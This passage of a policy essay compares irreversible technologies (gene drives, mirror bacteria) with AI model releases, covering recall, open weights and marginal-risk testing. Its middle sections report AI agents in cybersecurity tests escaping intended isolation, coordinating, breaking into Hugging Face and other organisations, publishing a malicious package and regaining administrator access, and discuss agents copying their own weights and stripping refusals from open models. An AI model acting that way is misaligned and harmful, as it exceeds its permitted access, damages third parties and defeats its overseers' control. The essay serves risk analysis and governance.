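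Researchers could also use a drive that fades out to test effects in the wild that they can't test in cages. If they used one to make *Anopheles gambiae* rare in a single valley for a few years, they could see what happened to bats, fish and malaria there, and then stop. They would still not learn how a self-spreading drive evolves across a continent. A temporary drive is also a poor substitute for a self-spreading one, because people would have to keep releasing mosquitoes everywhere malaria occurs. Noble and colleagues consider self-spreading drives best suited to problems like malaria, where people want to reach every wild population of a species, but the same ability to spread makes a trial hard to contain.

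### Malaria deaths and ecological unknowns

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Suppose a gene drive has an even chance of working and, if it works, would prevent a fifth of these deaths, none of which would be prevented otherwise. Each year of delay would then lead to 61,000 more deaths on average, a loss as permanent as any ecological damage. Nobody knows the true figures, but they would have to be very small for the harm from delay to be negligible.

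Nobody has a comparable estimate for the ecological harm. Federica Bernardini, who develops these drives at Imperial College, cites environmental studies suggesting that whole food chains don't depend on the targeted mosquitoes. She adds in NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* that other insects may fill their role without carrying malaria. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso, thinks the environmental consequences could be unpredictable and wants a moratorium on the research.

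Tapsoba's warning is much vaguer than the one Molina and Rowland gave about ozone, and it is hard to weigh against 610,000 deaths. But researchers can make it more specific without releasing anything, by studying what eats the mosquitoes already living in the wild. Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium at Imperial College and Oxford, is carrying out environmental and insect studies in Ghana. The consortium does not expect a field trial for some years, so ecological research finished by then would cause no deaths through delay. Postponing that research until a drive is ready could delay the drive's use while people continue to die of malaria.

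By autumn 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Scientists in Uganda are studying a strain that produces mostly males but contains no drive. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) reports that researchers there have engineered local mosquitoes that suppress malaria parasites taken from infected children. The researchers keep the DNA-cutting tool in a second strain, so the protective genes cannot drive themselves through a population unless the two strains mate. This sensibly postpones the irreversible step while they learn whether the protection works.

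Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's activities in August 2025 and later ended the project. The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, while Target Malaria said that its team had complied with national law since 2012. If a neighbour such as Ghana released a self-spreading drive, Burkina Faso still could not stop mosquitoes carrying it from flying in.

Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. UA.News reports that he also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. Probably no one could stop a self-spreading drive once it was released. Neighbouring countries therefore need to agree before the first field trial, because by full deployment it may be too late for them to decide. International rules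 are not yet adequate for this. In 2024 a UN expert group was still working on guidance for assessing the risks of gene-drive mosquitoes, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) describes that guidance as voluntary.

### A warning before the first mirror bacterium

Researchers can study gene-drive mosquitoes in cages, but mirror bacteria do not exist, so the case against making them rests on theory and on experiments with ordinary organisms and molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal of their field, but their analysis persuaded them that nobody should make one.

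Many of life's molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. Immune systems recognise a microbe largely by the shape of its molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. They argue that a bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape all three. It could then cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it.

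The 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria when no experiment had gone wrong and nobody had been hurt. The same was true when Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, but CFCs were already in mass production, whereas the 38 scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Researchers who argue against their own ambitions can still be wrong, but they deserve a little more trust than usual.

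The danger is uncertain and depends on several conditions. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, so it might grow poorly outdoors or not survive there. The Straits Times describes the warning as being about a "sufficiently robust" bacterium, and Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, say only that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20 per cent chance to each of three conditions: that the organism survives outdoors, that it defeats immune systems, and that it spreads faster than people can respond. The chance of all three is then 0.8 per cent. By the formula for the largest acceptable probability of harm, creating the organism would make sense only if its benefits exceeded 1/124 of the loss, and the loss might include much of the living world.

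The benefits are far smaller than that. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not break them down easily, but chemists can make them without a living mirror organism, and the molecules do not multiply. The 38 scientists want that work to continue. Not creating the organism therefore gives up very little, which meets one of Gardiner's conditions for choosing the option with the best worst case. With gene drives, the same caution could result in tens of thousands of deaths a year.

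Even scientists who usually defend risky experiments have reached this conclusion. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson discusses a June 2026 paper by Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, whom he calls fierce supporters of gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities. Imperiale and Casadevall ask whether an experiment addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed its risks and benefits, and whether anyone can minimise the risks. Mirror organisms fail this test, and if an escape would threaten human existence, they write, "even the remotest possibility of that occurring must be taken seriously". Because mirror bacteria have a plausible way of doing harm, the case against them is less open to the objection of Pascal's mugging than that sentence would be alone.

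### Evidence of safety without the organism

According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, the 38 scientists think nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, and it is hard to see how they could meet it.

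The obvious test of how dangerous mirror bacteria are would require creating them. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a report by the research institute RAND, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. A sealed laboratory would not remove the danger, because it could leak, and RAND's *Mirror Life* adds that knowledge of how to reproduce such an organism could spread quickly. Harmless studies of single mirror-image molecules could show whether some parts of the immune system respond to them. Reassuring results would suggest that the danger is less likely, but they would not show how a complete organism behaves or what it might evolve into.

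There is no natural substitute for the test either. The physicists who defended particle colliders could cite billions of years of cosmic rays striking the Moon, but nobody knows of a mirror bacterium that has ever lived. Requiring compelling evidence may therefore amount to an indefinite ban. For most technologies that would be a serious objection, as it was to the strictest rule in the World Charter for Nature. It matters less here because so little is lost by waiting, and people can lift the ban if somebody finds a safe way to get the evidence.

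### The American funding ban

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Eleven days later, Parker and colleagues, who seem to have overlooked the footnote, wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses to mirror life.

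Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear the new gain-of-function policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November, will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their objection has some merit for research on existing viruses, which can help people prepare vaccines, but little for research on mirror organisms, which pose no threat unless someone creates them.

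The ban has large gaps. It covers only federal funding, and the policy acknowledges that stopping other American funders would take new legislation. Institutions without federal funding are encouraged but not required to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. The ban generally does not cover purely computational work, and the policy does not define a mirror organism or specify how early in the process of making one the ban begins. American rules also do not bind laboratories in other countries. RAND wants the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and openness about research, because secrecy would create suspicion and one successful laboratory anywhere could be enough to cause the harm.

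## Which AI releases can be taken back

An AI developer that regrets a release can sometimes do much more about it than a laboratory whose gene drive has begun to spread. What the developer can do depends mainly on who holds the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that the developer of a hosted model has no way to intervene in a copy once somebody has downloaded it. But even a model that never leaves the developer's servers can have irreversible effects, as two companies found in the summer of 2026.

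### Control by form of release

The developer of a hosted model can check each request before running the model, check the answer before sending it, and record both. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that the developer can require users to identify themselves and block them at any time. After people used Anthropic's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

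A developer can also keep a model for its own staff or offer it only to selected customers. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model this way because of cybersecurity concerns. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary later, at the point where anyone can download the weights.

| What the developer can do | Internal use | Selected customers | Public hosted access | Published weights |
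|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, if staff check the records | Yes, and it knows each customer | Yes, but some users hide who they are | No |
| Limit use | Yes | Yes, by contract and by technical limits | Yes, though users can open extra accounts | Only through a licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Update safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in a new version, which people may ignore |
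| Revoke access | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a banned user may return | No |
| Retire the model | Yes | Yes, subject to contracts | Yes, though users may object | It can stop distributing the file, but others can go on sharing it |

The column for selected customers assumes that they use the model on the developer's servers. If they receive the weights instead, the developer has to rely on its contracts with them and the security of their computers. The table also covers only what a developer can do. To take a release back, somebody must also notice a problem and be willing to lose a customer or a product over it.

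### Why published copies stay out of reach

Anyone with a published model's file, some software and suitable hardware can run it without contacting the developer. The developer could add a program that checks online for permission whenever the model starts, but people who run the model on their own machines could remove the program. If the developer publishes a safer version, anyone can keep the old one. People can also compress the model, merge it with others or connect it to software tools, and Toh and Jain point out that the developer may not know about it.

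Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. The term means that someone has altered a model to stop it from refusing requests. The developers of the original models cannot switch off these altered versions. The figure is a count of search results, so it does not measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

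Suppose a developer tries to have every copy of a model deleted, and succeeds with each copy with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of eliminating all *n* copies is then

*q*ⁿ

One surviving copy of a model is enough to replace all the others, so taking back a release means deleting every copy. If each copy independently has a 99 per cent chance of being deleted, the chance of deleting them all is about 37 per cent for a hundred copies and one in 23,000 for a thousand. The real odds are probably worse, because the people who most want to keep a dangerous model will hide it.

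The developer's best chance to take back a release therefore comes before the first download. NTIA cites a comment by GitHub, a code-sharing site, that even material posted publicly is obscure by default. If an unknown programmer posts a model by mistake and removes it an hour later, perhaps nobody has downloaded it. A well-known company can't count on that. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) reports that outside developers had copied about 512,000 lines of it within hours. Anthropic kept control of the models behind the tool because the code didn't include their weights, but it would have had just as little time to remove weights published by mistake.

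Size makes some models easier to suppress. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes at least eight specialised chips. Even compressed to one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Many people would rent the hardware instead, and NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. Orders to a few cloud companies might end most use of a very large model, even if copies of the file remained on thousands of disks. This protection is temporary, because people can wait for cheaper chips or find better ways to compress the model.

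### What switching off a model leaves behind

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The tests involved *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they gained access and broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

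A model that only the developer's own staff use is the easiest kind to withdraw, and OpenAI did withdraw this one. OpenAI reports that it had shut down all known work with the model and closely related models by 23 July, though it found and shut down one more version six days later. It moved the weights to restricted storage and stopped training and running models derived from the main one. But the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. The attack had died down a week before that, when many of the test runs had ended and the agents were finding little that helped them. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in a related test and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

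Shutting down the model did not repair anything at Hugging Face. Agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they had also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and advised users to replace theirs. That part of the damage was reversible, though it took many people's time. Nobody can make data secret again after strangers have copied it, although this matters little if the data are useless to them.

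The agents had also left material behind in OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to clean up its systems as well as withdraw the model that had caused most of the trouble.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told otherwise. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 outside systems. One belonged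 to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's systems. In another incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

A recall could hardly be much faster than one hour, but this one was still too slow for those 15 systems. Anthropic found the intrusions themselves only in late July, although the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of that month had detected anything. Spot checks would probably have missed the intrusions too, because a random sample of 500 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including one of the six.

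Both companies had turned off safeguards used in their public products so they could measure everything the models could do. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI thinks its own would have detected it. This is plausible, though each company is judging its own product. If they are right, a model can be more dangerous during internal testing than after release. A rule that applied only from the day of release would not have covered either incident.

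### Theft, imitation and dependence

A hosted model can also become harder to withdraw if someone steals its weights, and the developer may not know that this has happened. The thief can do everything that people can do with a published model. The developer can improve its security, but it cannot get the file back. People with permission to use the weights can also leak them. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked online within weeks, a case that NTIA cites.

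An agent with enough access to its developer's systems could also copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere. Anthropic reports that no model did this in its three incidents. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in partly by tightening access to its model weights. The risk of theft lasts as long as the developer keeps the weights, so a developer that wants to get rid of a dangerous model permanently has to delete them as well as shut down the service.

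People can imitate a model without having its weights. In a method called *distillation*, they send the model many questions, save the answers and train another model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released small models distilled from its own large reasoning model. According to Solaiman and colleagues, these performed relatively well, and one with 8 billion weights could run on a personal computer. By comparison, the hardware for DeepSeek v3, from which the company had built the large reasoning model, cost at least $256,000.

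Outsiders can also try to imitate a hosted model by training their own model on its answers, if they can question it often enough. If the developer later retires the original, the outsiders keep both the answers and the model they trained. When OpenAI withdrew its internal model, it could also stop the models derived from it because it controlled them, but it could not have stopped one on somebody else's machines. Limits on requests help somewhat because collecting enough answers takes time and money, and the imitation may be weaker than the original. If the developer discovers a danger within days, outsiders may not have had time to collect many answers.

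A year after a model's release, withdrawing it may no longer remove its abilities from the world, even if nobody has copied it, because open-weight models may have caught up. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. By withdrawing the model, the developer can still avoid contributing to the harm, and a delay of some months may give others time to prepare.

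Users can also come to depend on a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. OpenAI could technically withdraw GPT-4o, but it wasn't willing to lose that much goodwill. This was an ordinary product change, and users might have accepted it more readily if OpenAI had told them the old model was dangerous. But a hospital that has organised its work around a model can't replace it overnight, whatever the reason. Developers can make the change easier by giving long notice, but this helps little when the danger is urgent.

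Users who depend on a model have a reason to prefer one that nobody can withdraw. The developer of a hosted model can change it without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, whereas people who run their own copy can keep the same version. Hugging Face had a more pressing reason during the July break-in, when its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. The safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the attack records inside the company. Hugging Face does not treat this as an argument against safeguards, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves. If many companies follow this advice, there will be more copies that no developer can recall.

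### What a recall under EU law could achieve

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider, usually the developer, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). This power took effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 93*), and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

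The Commission can also use milder measures. *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk) allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts and access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, roughly one that could do large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce the risk. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

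The Act is less clear about what recalling a model would involve, because it defines recall only for AI systems, such as finished products that contain a model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines recalling a system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. It defines withdrawal as preventing a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. If the Commission applied the same meanings to a hosted model, the developer could comply by shutting off access.

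Returning a model with published weights would achieve nothing, because people can send back a file and keep a copy. The developer also has no way to disable it. Removal from service is more promising, because companies that offer the model to customers could stop. The definition covers measures that aim at a recall, so a developer might satisfy it by taking down its own files, asking platforms to do the same, ending the licence and warning the users it knows about. These steps could greatly reduce use of the model in the EU, especially if it is too large to run outside a data centre, but they would do little about private copies or copies in other countries. Car recalls work partly because drivers want safe brakes, whereas someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to cooperate.

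The Commission's power to request measures can cover models that companies give away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces a definition under which a company makes a model available on the market if it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A hobbyist who shares an altered version for no commercial purpose may fall outside that definition.

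The Commission's recall power probably does not cover models still under development either. An explanatory passage of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. So the Commission probably could not have recalled the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, even if its powers had been in force that July. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already on sale, but recalling it would not have recovered the data its agents had copied.

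The Commission's power to restrict a model is probably most useful when a developer already sells hosted access and plans to publish the weights. At that point the model is on the market, so the Commission can evaluate it and ask the developer not to publish. The developer still controls every copy, unless someone has stolen the weights.

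## What must be shown before model weights are published

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later evidence can bring them back, so the tests that matter most are those it runs beforehand. Much of the debate about what those tests should show concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

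Suppose the chance that somebody carries out a certain kind of attack, using textbooks, search engines and models that anyone can download, is already 2 per cent each year. If a new model would raise that to 2.1 per cent, its marginal risk is a tenth of a percentage point. The model may answer dangerous questions very well and still add this little, because attackers could have found most of the answers elsewhere.

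### How marginal risk became the usual test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, used the idea to explain why researchers kept disagreeing about open weights. One researcher might show that an open-weight model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, and another might answer that the information is on the internet anyway. Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who analyses such a danger to take six steps:

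1. Name the threat, and say who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A check of seven misuse studies against this list found six incomplete. The danger they describe may still be real, but none of the six shows by itself that open weights increase it.

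Kapoor and colleagues also found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because people can adapt an open-weight image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, while editing photographs by hand takes skill. They found a low marginal risk from software that searches for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They were writing in February 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that assumption should be checked again before anyone relies on it.

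NTIA (2024) advised the US government that July to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the models then available. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that the agency based this conclusion on the risks specific to open weights rather than those of AI in general. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which experts from 30 countries helped to write, also used this approach. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite that report's complaint that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists.

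The estimated risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 2 per cent without a new model, 2.1 per cent if the developer offers it only on its own servers, and 2.4 per cent if it publishes the weights. Publication then adds 0.4 percentage points compared with keeping the model secret, but 0.3 compared with hosting it. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, the developer might claim responsibility for only two months of extra risk. All three comparisons are defensible, but a developer that wants to publish has a reason to prefer the last, because it makes the added risk look smallest. Zhang reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found shared baselines hard to establish.

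Kapoor and colleagues accept that their six steps are not a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps do not include weighing the added risk against the benefits, and they cover only dangers already identified.

### When the baseline moves

Each published model becomes part of "what is already possible" for the next one. If the risk starts at *R* and each release adds a share *g* to the risk left by the last, the risk after *n* releases is

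*R*(1 + *g*)ⁿ

If each release raises the existing risk by 3 per cent, ten releases raise it by 34 per cent and 24 releases more than double it. Each developer can still truthfully report that its own model adds only 3 per cent.

Some developers share this objection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

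A defender of the marginal test can reply that a developer decides only about its own model. If the other nine publish regardless, one developer's refusal means the risk rises by 30 per cent instead of 34, and people who would have used its model go without something useful. Defences also improve between releases. If they cut the risk by 3 per cent each time, the risk after all ten releases is about 1 per cent lower than at the start.

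The point about a single developer is correct, but all ten can make it, and together they still produce the 34 per cent. A company can reasonably use this argument, but it is a poor basis for a government rule that covers all ten. Whether the point about defences holds depends on the threat. A software company may be able to fix a security hole within days of learning about it, but a country that needs new vaccines or better hospitals may take years to get them. Anyone who relies on improving defences should have to show that those defences are keeping up.

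An absolute ceiling would solve the problem of the moving baseline. If people would accept at most 20 per cent more risk than today, the first six releases could go ahead and the seventh could not. The seventh would be blocked because it takes the total over the limit, though its developer might call this unfair, since the model adds hardly more risk than the first one did. A more serious difficulty is that absolute risk is harder to measure. Testers can compare two models by giving both the same questions, but to set a ceiling they also have to know how scores relate to the number of real attacks.

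### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, the larger with about 120 billion weights. Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe only the model as released, and people can remove the safeguards from published weights. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and tested the modified models without publishing them. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

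On a test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, experts score roughly 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains what the company wanted to learn. It asked whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. This is an absolute standard. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, which is a marginal one. The results for the altered versions were as follows:

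| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High | One point better on one of four in-house tests and worse on the other three; about equal on average in four tests run with outsiders | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 in the tests run with outsiders | Not compared |
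| Human experts | Better at some written questions, but worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Not measured |

In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. On hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They think making this many attempts might be practical for well-funded attackers searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

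OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. The exception was a test that scientists with doctorates wrote from protocols they had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online. On that test, gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open-weight models, both as released and as altered. Since no model could have looked up those protocols, this may be the most informative comparison.

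The other comparisons probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had little specialised training material, used simple software tools and relied mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Some results were noisy by several percentage points. The evidence supports their conclusion that the added risk was small, but it does not show that the risk was zero. OpenAI judged its own evidence, and outsiders took part in only some of the tests.

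### What other developers have shown since

OpenAI's tests were thorough by the standards of the field. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. At the time, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month.

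The usual estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year is only an average. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that Kimi K2.5, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in January 2026, set records for searching and browsing. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

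In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. If open-weight models trailed by six to twelve months in biology, as they have in general ability, they reached a similar level between January and July 2026. That is a guess, because general ability is a poor guide to biological danger, and it will remain one until developers of open-weight models run and publish the kind of tests that OpenAI did.

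*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a similar contrast. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 with minimal constraints, although it scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. Either Anthropic was too cautious, DeepSeek was too careless, or the two models differed in ways that general tests do not measure. Outsiders could not tell which, because Anthropic had not disclosed its exact tests and thresholds.

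Better tests may not settle such questions. In February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes the company's warning that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. He also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, requiring proof of safety would stop most releases of powerful open-weight models, while blocking only those proven dangerous would let most of them through until something went wrong.

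### Why a published model can become more dangerous

A good test before release can also go out of date, because people may later find ways to do more with the published weights. They can give the model a better search tool, write software that divides a long job among several copies, let it reason for longer or train it further. Casper and colleagues call the gap between what a model can already do and what people might later get it to do a "capability overhang". Anyone who invents a better tool can use it with every suitable model already published, so an old model's practical abilities may rise for years and are unlikely to fall.

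Cheaper computing has the same effect. If computing cost a tenth of its August 2025 price, the 367 attempts that gpt-oss needed on hard puzzles would cost about as much as 37 did then. Wallace and colleagues looked for such effects, but could test only tools that already existed. Their extra methods raised hacking scores by at most four percentage points, and letting the model answer repeatedly and choose its most common answer did not help in biology.

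Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever a model's tools or abilities change materially. If a published model does badly on a later test, its developers can warn defenders and use the result in decisions about the next model, but they cannot make the weights private again. They therefore need a margin of safety when they publish. Tse and colleagues would create one by treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted model. Nobody has a sound basis for saying how much lower, because researchers do not yet understand how far a model's abilities can exceed what tests before release show.

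### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that there is little for anyone to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving certain texts out of training keeps a model ignorant afterwards. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the documents. For the others, a program flagged any document that contained two or more terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a second program restored harmless documents in the last phase of training. Together, the two programs needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

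The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous subjects and equally well on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The filtering was substantially resistant to this. By contrast, several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

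This is an impressive improvement, but a determined attacker could do much more. The 300 million tokens amount to about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They hope that a shortage of expert text will hold attackers back, and mention that a set of harmless stand-ins and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, think it is unclear how much this would hinder attackers.

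The filter also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. This weakness matters less where the information is easy to find, because an attacker would not need the model to get it, but more if the model can combine scattered facts that a novice would not know how to put together.

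The results may not hold for the most capable models. The models in the experiments were small, less able than other open-weight models of their size, and tested with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose biology collections had not been cut. Perhaps half the text was still enough to learn from. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know about software also helps defenders protect it.

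Developers have to filter training data before or during training. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model cannot simply remove what the model learned from the relevant data, and may have to retrain it from the start. A company that hopes to publish a model's weights therefore has to start preparing evidence of safety before the model exists.

### What openness adds

Publishing model weights has marginal benefits as well as harms. Anyone who starts from Meta's published Llama 2 models avoids the cost of training them, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate at around $6 million at early 2024 computing prices. Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims and keeps a few companies from deciding alone what AI may be used for. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study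 the effects of filtering.

The argument that publishing model weights helps defenders has grown stronger in 2026. Hugging Face's staff, for example, needed an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders can respond faster if they can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. In support, they cite the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that the chipmaker Nvidia announced later in July.

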